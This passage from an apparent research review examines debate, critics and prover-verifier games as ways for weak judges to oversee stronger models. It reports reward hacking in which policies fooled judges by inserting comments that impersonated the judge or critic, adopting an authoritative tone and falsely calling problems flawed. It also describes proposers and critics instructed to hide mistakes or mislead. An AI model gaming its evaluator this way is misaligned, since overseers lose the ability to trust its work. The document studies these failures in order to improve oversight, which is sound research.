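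Over successive rounds, the policy needed more training to find convincing errors. Kirchner and colleagues also ran separate attacks on judges with about a hundredth of the policy's training compute. After the first round, they could not fool these judges within 8,000 training steps. Judges a tenth of that size remained vulnerable for several more rounds. Judges as large as the policy did not become harder to fool, possibly because the policy could more easily predict their mistakes.

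Even with the labels, the judge can learn to recognize style instead of errors if helpful and misleading solutions are written differently. This seems to have happened with a reward that put matching the assigned role (correct for helpful solutions, incorrect for misleading ones) ahead of persuasiveness. A small classifier could still tell the two kinds of solution apart late in training, and the judge did not become steadily more robust. With the reward that worked best, the two kinds became nearly indistinguishable in style.

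People benefited too. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. As training progressed, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the trained model solved substantially more problems. Training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to read. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors when checking those solutions as when checking less optimized ones.

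People also seemed to get worse at catching the misleading solutions, but that evidence comes from a pilot with only ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the decline. If they instead improved with practice, the real decline would be larger than the one measured.

The policy that produced readable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker judge can check.

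This success depended on an answer key for every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy only for convincing the judge, while still retraining the judge on labelled solutions between rounds. The policy generally took longer to exploit each new judge, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' analysis of fresh labels. But in the pilot, people did not become significantly better at judging its solutions. For problems without labels, developers would have to hope that skills learned on labelled problems transfer, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

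### Retrieval or better verification?

Most of debate's early success came from retrieving evidence. In the single-turn experiment, excerpts alone raised judges' accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding arguments didn't raise it further. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' data, judges did better with the verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. When debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering by themselves.

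Human consultants, who argued without an opponent, quoted more of the story than debaters did, but their judges were less accurate because nobody had a reason to quote the lines the consultants avoided. This gives debate an advantage for questions about long documents, company records or large codebases, where decisive evidence exists but the judge has no time to find it.

There is much less evidence that arguing helps judges verify reasoning, and it comes mainly from GPT-3.5's improvement on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. *RLAC* and prover-verifier games improved verification more clearly, but they used Wikipedia, test cases or answer keys. Without an answer key, a critic in mathematics can win only by persuading the judge. It can do this honestly by reducing its objection to something the judge can work out, such as 1,150 divided by 400.

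## Does training against a live critic keep the policy accurate?

In the most direct test so far, training against a live critic kept the policy accurate. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on competition mathematics to convince a weaker judge, without a critic, then trained the same starting model with a critic that learned alongside it. The policy trained without a critic became more accurate for a while and then got worse. The policy that faced a critic peaked slightly higher and stayed near its peak. Arcadia Alignment also found that adding a critic helps, but the critic hardly needed to improve in its experiments, so it is less clear that the critic has to learn.

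### How the training worked

The policy was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the AIME, the American competition that the typing problem comes from. Kenton and colleagues trained on half the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

One policy plays both the proposer and the critic. As the proposer, it reasons in private before writing a solution, and the critic and the judge see only the solution. The proposer's reward is *r*, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. To train the policy as a proposer, the program samples several solutions to one problem, has the critic attack each one once, and compares the rewards. To train it as a critic, the program keeps one solution and compares several critiques of it. Critiques had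 a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, because without one the critic learned to exploit the judge.

In a comparison run, a program set the reward by checking each answer against the ground truth. This run shows roughly how accurate the policy could become if the reward were always correct.

### What the policy learned

Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts match the truth, steadily fell. The policy's accuracy rose briefly and then fell.

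The policy won approval by adding comments to its solutions that approved its own work in the voice of the judge or the critic, as it did in the typing problem. About 90% of solutions contained this impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also relied on shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

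When training included a critic, the reward rose less, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation behavior.

In one exchange about two thirds of the way through training, a critique kept a convincing error from earning reward. In simplified form, three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* have a product of 1, their sum is *E*, the sum of their reciprocals is *F*, and *E* + *F* = 8. The task was to find the smallest possible value of *EF*. The proposer correctly showed that *E* cannot be below about 3.62, but then assumed that *E* could equal 3.62, which gave an answer of about 15.86.

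The critic objected that no three positive numbers have that sum, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one real root in that case. The judge could check this. At that value of *E*, three real roots would all have to be equal, and three equal numbers with a product of 1 add up to 3, not 3.62, so the judge rejected the answer. *E* cannot go below about 3.81, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The proposer's answer was off by less than 1%, so its size would not have alerted anyone.

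### How much of the gap did debate close?

Kenton and colleagues found the step at which each run was most accurate on the held-out problems, then combined the runs of each kind.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.74% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.30% |

Debate's share of the possible improvement is its gain over the judge alone, divided by the gain from ground truth:

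(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is much less certain than the three accuracies because it is one small difference divided by another. If the debate peak were 73.69%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the percentage would be 23%. If the ground-truth peak, which comes from a single run, were 75.85%, the bottom of its interval, the percentage would be 66%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak of the two judge-based methods. They say this is overconfident because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

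They also don't know why debate levelled off below the ground-truth run. One possible reason is that some wrong answers have flaws the critic can't find, so training doesn't remove those answers.

### Why keeping the peak matters more than its height

Comparing peak accuracy makes the judge-only method look better than it would in practice, because Kenton and colleagues needed the ground truth to find the peaks. A developer without the ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

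In this example, the peak accuracies of 72.6% for the judge-only policy and 74.7% for the debate policy are measured, but the rest of each curve is invented. Both policies start at 65%. The judge-only policy peaks a fifth of the way through the run, then falls steadily to 55%. The debate policy takes twice as long to peak and stays there. A developer who stops at a random moment would get an average accuracy of 64.8% with the judge alone and 72.8% with debate, a gap of 8 points compared with 2 between the peaks. A developer who trusted the judge-only reward would do even worse, because that reward keeps rising and they would train to the end, deploying a policy that is right 55% of the time.

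Some of debate's stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A policy that learns more slowly takes longer to learn to exploit the judge. But slower training alone would not explain debate's higher peak accuracy, and after accuracy stopped rising, it stayed level for well over half of the run. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would show how much of the difference remains.

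### A weaker judge needs a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer realistically solve the problems itself. The judge-only policy exploited this judge faster than it had exploited the standard judge. Adding a critique slowed the judge's decline, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. The policy's accuracy was lowest with the judge alone, higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal.

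When the weakened judge was given both a critique and a rebuttal, the policy trained on it was nearly as accurate as the policy trained on the standard judge with a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This fits the selection model, in which even a poor judge can train an accurate policy. Adding a rebuttal didn't help with the standard judge, which was already performing reasonably well without one.

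In one of these debates, the problem gives *y* = ¾*x* and *x*<sup>*y*</sup> = *y*<sup>*x*</sup> and asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of *x* + *y*, written as a fraction in lowest terms. The proposer correctly answered 529. The critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative in the solution but didn't say what was wrong. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and restated what its sign showed. The judge accepted the answer in four sentences.

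Many rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read a rebuttal, and the proposers' opening solutions were better. Kenton and colleagues count this as tentative evidence for longer debates, because only the opening solution matters after training.

### Policies told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could also correct a policy that starts out trying to mislead. They used a mild version of this, instructing the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, often clumsily. In one solution, it tried five cases, found that none worked, and gave 1,024 as its answer anyway. In another, it told the judge that it was supposed to be giving a wrong answer.

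Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to a similar peak, with or without a critic. Late in training, the solutions looked like those of a policy given normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than constructing a convincing lie. The policy trained against the judge alone then went on to exploit the judge, as before, while the policy trained with a critic kept its accuracy better.

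With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead by defending wrong answers and attacking correct ones. The judge's verdicts became worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. This resembles the invented "bluffing critic" row in the opening section's table, where the policy improves even though many verdicts are wrong.

These results provide little evidence about a model with a deeply trained tendency to deceive. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and the reward here never favoured following it.

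### Alternatives that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried two less resource-intensive ways to protect the judge without a critic. In one, they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped a correct solution would make the mistakes in a wrong one easier to see. The policy exploited this set-up faster than the ordinary set-up because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When both solutions are wrong, the more convincing one still earns the full reward.

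The other idea was to make the policy write its solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format diverted the policy's effort from the mathematics.

A judge could also work out its own answer before assessing the policy's. Zhou tested this with a model that trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics. During training, the share of answers the judge approved had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, as it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2% of them.

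However, that judge could solve about 93% of the problems the policy got wrong, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems. If this judge insisted on its own answers, it would reject many correct solutions, and where it reliably made the same mistake, it would reward the policy for copying it.

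### Testing debate without training

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*n* to study the proposer and the critic separately. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, for longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500 per question. A judge was then asked whether each solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" became the score.

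The procedure is called nested because it optimizes the critic inside each of the proposer's choices. Let *J*(*a*, *c*) be the judge's score for solution *a* after critique *c*. If the critic draws *m* critiques and keeps the most damaging one, the solution's value is

*V<sub>m</sub>*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *w<sub>m</sub>*(*c*) *J*(*a*, *c*),

where *w<sub>m</sub>*(*c*) is the chance that the critic ends up with critique *c*. The proposer then draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. When *m* is 1, every critique has the same weight and the value is a plain average, so the critic is not optimized at all.

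The invented scores below show when optimizing the critic makes a difference. Each solution has four possible critiques.

| Solution | Judge's scores | Value, *m* = 1 | Value, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Wrong, and one critique exposes the flaw | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, and two critiques expose the flaw | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

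If only one critique in four exposes the flaw, the wrong solution ends up slightly ahead of the correct one with an unoptimized critic, but well behind it with an optimized critic. If two in four expose the flaw, the correct solution comes out ahead with either critic. An optimized critic therefore helps most when real flaws are hard but not impossible to find.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and the arguments with its reasoning mode turned off. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a much weaker model. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids) and miniF2F (mathematical statements to prove in the formal language Lean). The researchers mostly chose questions that Claude answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time.

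Optimizing the proposer against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this decline. In Lean, the critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but in Lean it raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy.

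A longer debate also lets the models reason for more tokens, which alone might explain the gains. To test this, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better in Lean, so those proofs seem to depend more on sustained work by one model than on criticism.

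### An ordinary critic was almost enough

Optimizing the critic did not detectably change the proposer's average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Prompting a model to attack the solution, without optimizing it, provided almost all of the benefit. The same pattern appeared with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen roughly at random. But the samples were small, and the estimates grew noisier as optimization increased, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

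The effect of optimizing the critic also varied between problems, which the averages don't show. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where finding a counterexample was difficult but possible for the model. On another problem, where even the best critique didn't contain a working counterexample, it reduced accuracy.

One of the problems where it helped was to find how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. One critique tested the formula on two arms of length 1, where it gives 6 steps. The critique also calculated 6, so it found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 steps for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

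The correct value is 5. The walk reaches one arm on the first step, returns to the centre on the second, and then needs three more steps on average to reach the other arm. The formula does fail here, but both critiques miscalculated. The judge reached the right verdict because a critique gave it a definite but wrong number that contradicted the formula. A critic optimized to win this judge's verdicts could learn to produce definite numbers whether or not they were right.

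A follow-up analysis posted under the study compared two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, because it gave a steadier estimate of how well each solution stood up to criticism. Picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic accessed through an API did no better than the judge alone and sometimes did worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. But they report this result in one sentence, alongside runs that allowed draws, and give no figures, so the evidence is weak for such a strong conclusion.

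Other training experiments give some support to updating the critic during training. In the biography experiment in *RLAC*, the share of a fixed critic's objections that targeted correct facts soon rose to about 81%. With a critic that kept learning, the share rose more slowly and reached only about 60% by the sixteenth round. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a critic that advises an agent instead of opposing it. Freezing the critic lowered final performance. On a simulated shopping site, the frozen critic did well early in training but fell behind later, when the agent's remaining mistakes were subtler.

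The amount of optimization could therefore explain why the two findings differ. Drawing *n* solutions and keeping the best can make any one solution at most *n* times as likely as before. With best-of-20, an error that starts as one solution in 10,000 can never exceed one in 500. In reinforcement learning, the gains compound from step to step, and impersonation eventually appeared in almost every solution. A fixed critic may stop all the convincing errors that are common at the start and still miss a rare one that long training would make common. In some of Arcadia Alignment's runs with a critic, accuracy started to turn downwards, which may be an early sign of this.

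But best-of-*n* is sometimes strong enough to reveal the problem. It led the proposer to exploit the judge on the programming problems when there was no critic, and Zhou also reproduced judge exploitation with best-of-*n* on code and competition mathematics. Errors that get past both a judge and a competent critic must be rare at the start, so best-of-*n* probably can't reveal them.

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning favors exploits that work on many questions. Best-of-*n* selects solutions separately for each question, so a trick that works on one is no more likely to be selected on another. Reinforcement learning updates one set of weights for all questions, so rewarding a trick on one makes it more likely on the rest. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this. Impersonating the judge can spread this way because the policy can add the same approving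 comments to any solution.

Kenton and colleagues found evidence of such carry-over when they trained the policy on only a fifth of the usual problems. The policy did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones when it was trained with ground-truth rewards, but this gap was considerably smaller with the judge's rewards. Learning to convince the judge, honestly or not, carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's mistakes are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

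Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, help connect the two explanations. They planted known tricks in a small model's behaviour, then trained the model against several model judges. A trick took hold only after the judge had rewarded it a few hundred times, and only in runs on hard problems, where a rewarded answer has more influence on the next update. In reinforcement learning, those rewards can come from hundreds of different problems, whereas a rare trick has almost no chance to accumulate them in a pool of 50 solutions to one question.

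The critics also differed. Arcadia Alignment's prompt told the critic not to concede, whereas Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training and rarely did so later. A judge gains little from a frozen critic that keeps conceding. Part of what the critic learned in training may therefore have been not to concede, which a prompt can achieve with less compute.

It is also unclear how long the critic must keep learning. When Kenton and colleagues matched players from nearby points in training, the critic stopped showing consistent progress about a quarter of the way through the run, and the proposer stopped at about 40%, but accuracy held up for the rest of the run. A critic may need only a limited period of training, or it may have kept adapting to the proposer's new habits without becoming stronger overall, which a comparison of nearby checkpoints could easily miss.

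*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when a policy and its evaluator keep adapting to each other with no outside check, both can settle on the same shortcuts. In *RLAC*, the validator limited this danger by rejecting false objections. In mathematics debates without an answer key, the fixed judge is the only check, and both players gain by exploiting it. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different policy and judge, and saw the proposer's accuracy rise while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

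A fair test of whether the critic must learn would use the same policy, judge, prompt and word limit in every run and vary only the point at which the critic stops learning. One run would freeze the critic at the start, another would freeze it after a quarter of training, and a third would never freeze it. If the amount of optimization explains the disagreement, accuracy in the first run should match accuracy in the third for a while and then fall. If carry-over between problems also matters, the fall should come with tricks that spread across unrelated problems, and choosing the best of many solutions to each problem separately should not reproduce it.

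## Does the critic find the flaw it is rewarded for exposing?

The critic often does not find the flaw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let critics agree or disagree with answers to programming problems and grid puzzles, and found that the critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. To expose a flaw, a critic has to recognize that the answer is wrong, say where it goes wrong, and get the judge to see it. In the typing problem, a critic might suspect that 128 is too low without noticing the assumption about letter 9, or notice the assumption but explain it so badly that the judge accepts 128 anyway.

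### Knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why

Saunders and colleagues put the first two abilities, which they call discrimination and critique, on the same scale as generation, the ability to answer the question in the first place. Generation is scored by the average quality of the model's answers. The other two abilities are each used to choose between two answers from the same model. For discrimination, the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the experimenter keeps the one less likely to have one. For critique, the model writes an objection to each answer, a person judges how serious a flaw each objection reveals, and the experimenter keeps the answer with the less serious flaw.

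Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*. If a method picks the right answer in a share *s* of the pairs that contain exactly one, accuracy becomes

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s*.

In an invented example where *p* = 60%, choosing at random leaves accuracy at 60%. If choosing by the model's own estimates gives the correct answer in 75% of the mixed pairs, accuracy is 72%. If choosing by its critiques does so in only 60% of them, accuracy is 64.8%. The gap between generation and discrimination is then 12 points, and the gap between generation and critique is 4.8. The remaining 7.2 points, between critique and discrimination, represent knowledge that the model can use to choose an answer but does not put into words for a person.

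Saunders and colleagues found that discrimination and critique both beat generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. Critique can do better because the model may suggest a flaw it is unsure about and let a person check it.

For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable, so the better models still seemed able to detect flaws they did not point out. Some of that ability may be of no use to a critic, because a model might infer from a careless writing style that a summary is flawed without identifying any particular mistake.

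Saunders and colleagues asked writers to plant a subtle flaw in some summaries. Readers who saw up to eight model critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers working alone, but still missed it more than half the time. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work to computer code with a critic called CriticGPT. Elasky and colleagues summarize the two studies as showing that model critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critics can also invent problems.

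### Knowing the truth and getting it across

Kenton and colleagues tested the remaining step, from the critic to the judge. In their debate runs, the critic's reward had stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether the critic could do better, they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers.

In one run, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on held-out problems. In the other run, the critic earned reward when its comments led the judge to the true verdict, and its reward rose only slowly. The first run shows that the policy could learn to recognize wrong solutions, and convincing this judge was harder, though the two reward curves are not directly comparable because the tasks differ.

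Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard for critiques to change. Averaging more verdicts on each critique would reduce the noise, but it would not help if critiques don't change the verdicts.

The question put to the judge may also have contributed. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number. A judge who accepts that a step is faulty may therefore have to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which comes from checking one local error instead of the whole solution.

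This critic also had a harder task than a critic in ordinary debate, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The slow progress suggests that critics may struggle to get the truth across to a weak judge, but it does not measure how well they do when they only have to attack.

### When does a critique help a weaker judge?

Elasky and colleagues compared five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems, and two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters had no hidden source to quote. The critic read the answer and chose whether to agree with it. Nobody trained the models for these roles.

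In June 2026 the same researchers added three pairs working on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The table uses their main measure, macro-F1, which is the average of two scores. Using the symbols from the opening section, the first score measures how well the judge picks out right answers, and the second how well it picks out wrong ones:

F1 for right answers = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

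F1 for wrong answers = 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*).

If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8%. The judge's F1 score is 0.756 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.378.

| Task | Debater, then judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
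| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
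| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The consultants here chose their own answers, which answers Roger's objection to the 2024 comparisons. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on both puzzle pairs and on code with the larger Qwen models, but did not differ significantly from it on the other two code pairs. Debate also beat consultancy in mathematics with the larger Qwen models and gpt-oss. With gpt-oss, however, the judge did worse with consultancy than alone, and only as well with debate as alone.

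Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. On the three successful pairs in code and puzzles, convincing errors fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. For the larger Qwen models on code, they fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. About 26% of the programs were wrong, so the share of wrong programs the judge accepted fell from roughly 61% to 33%. It rejected hardly any more of the correct programs.

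The size of that last pair's gain depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues had told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through its own tests, which sometimes led it to report bugs that didn't exist. In one case, it overruled both debaters and claimed that a line of correct code would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the line just above it prevented that. With simpler instructions, the judge improved in consultancy and barely changed in debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

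In a comment under the June post, Julian Michael questioned the use of macro-F1 because it can favour a judge who accepts and rejects about equally often, even one who is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that guessing at the judges' actual acceptance rates would explain only about one point of the 14-point gain on code. On all five successful pairs, they also found significant gains in Youden's index, which is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Plain accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points on those pairs. The smallest gain was in mathematics with the larger Qwen models, where macro-F1 had risen by more than 15 points.

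### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why the original five pairs differ. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of taking its word for it.

The next table covers the first condition. Its critic figures are calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers that each critic endorsed or disputed.

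| Critic | Wrong answers endorsed | Right answers disputed | Critic's macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 22% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 51% | 3% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 27% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 53% | 4% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 37% | 16% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, where the critic was clearly better than the judge. This advantage explains the pattern better than the critic's raw ability does. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, yet in two of them its critiques did not help. That gap is therefore not enough for critiques to help, and the critic has to know something that its particular judge does not.

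Results with a larger judge support this explanation. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code tasks with the 122B model that also played the debaters, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could do on its own most of what the critic had done for the old one.

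For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in at least 91% of correct debate verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 31% after a debate and 16% when it saw a single critique. The smaller Qwen judge showed a similar but weaker drop.

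In one programming problem, a program had to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The program accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. Working alone, the Qwen judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After a critic explained what the smallest possible total was, the judge built a new test with three nodes and found that the program failed it.

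In the other problem, a program should have printed 1 when given 0, but it printed 4. The critic correctly said that the program failed on this input, though it wrongly said the output would be 0. The gpt-oss judge never ran the test. It described a nonexistent special rule in the program that would make it print 1, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from these five pairs whether each condition matters separately. A judge that blindly copied the critic would also improve whenever the critic was the better classifier. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's verdict without checking it. The larger Qwen judge's recall on code, meaning the share of cases it identified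 correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is due to difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Giving the gpt-oss judge a much better critic from another developer would distinguish between the two explanations. If its verdicts improved while it still did little checking, the first condition would be enough.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

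On the three successful pairs in code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The first critique already contained nearly everything the judge used. A second consultant was not a substitute for that critique. In a preliminary test on code, adding an independent consultant made no clear difference with the larger Qwen models and made the judge worse with the smaller ones.

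Rebuttals helped in Kenton and colleagues' training runs with a weakened judge, where proposers also wrote better opening solutions. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, so their result does not rule out that benefit.

### What critics miss and what they invent

In the second table, the critics made far more mistakes by endorsing wrong answers than by disputing right ones. The reviewing model found that the critic had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem in 85% to 100% of the missed flaws it examined. On a puzzle, for example, the critic might check whether the proposer had applied a rule correctly but not whether it was the right rule.

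Invented flaws were rare on puzzles and more common on code. A false rule is hard to defend when several examples contradict it, but a false account of what a program does can convince a judge who does not run it. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the trace.

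A correct classification can also hide a poor critique. In a pilot debate on mathematics, the proposer's final answer was right, but the argument depended on a claim about which sequence was best. The critic approved the claim without checking it. This is a success if the debate is scored on final answers, although the critic would probably have approved the same argument if the claim had been false.

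Debate sometimes appears to mislead judges because the answer key is wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs with debate, compared with 30% without a critic. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to flawed tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, which gives ten dates for January 1 to 10, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked them wrong. An automated review found flaws in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so the researchers used other tasks for their main results.

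The critic, proposer and judge in each pair also came from one model family, and the critic and proposer were the same model. Shared blind spots could explain why critics so often accepted the proposer's approach. Critics may also have accepted it because they read a finished solution before forming their own view. A commenter on the June post suggested testing critics from other families, which might notice different errors but be harder for the judge to follow. Elasky and colleagues said they expected shared blind spots to matter more and planned to run the test.

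### Arguing against one's own belief

Debate asks the critic to attack an answer even when it believes the answer is right. If such attacks are less convincing than sincere ones, the critic has less reason to bluff. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* offers some evidence that they are. Carro, Mester and colleagues asked four models their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeating and rewording each question. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, then had the models argue both sides with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

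When GPT-5-chat compared arguments that one model had written on the same question, it found those against the model's own belief clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and responded more to the opponent's points. Bad writing therefore does not explain why insincere arguments lost.

The judge's opinions may explain part of this. In debates with simultaneous speeches, it chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of who was arguing. If the debaters and the judge tend to share views, a debater defending its own belief is often also defending the judge's, and some of the success attributed to sincerity would come from that agreement. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether sincere critics help judges find the truth. When the models could pick a side and were told the judge had a personality that conflicted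 with their beliefs, they often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour.

### Is opposition needed at all?

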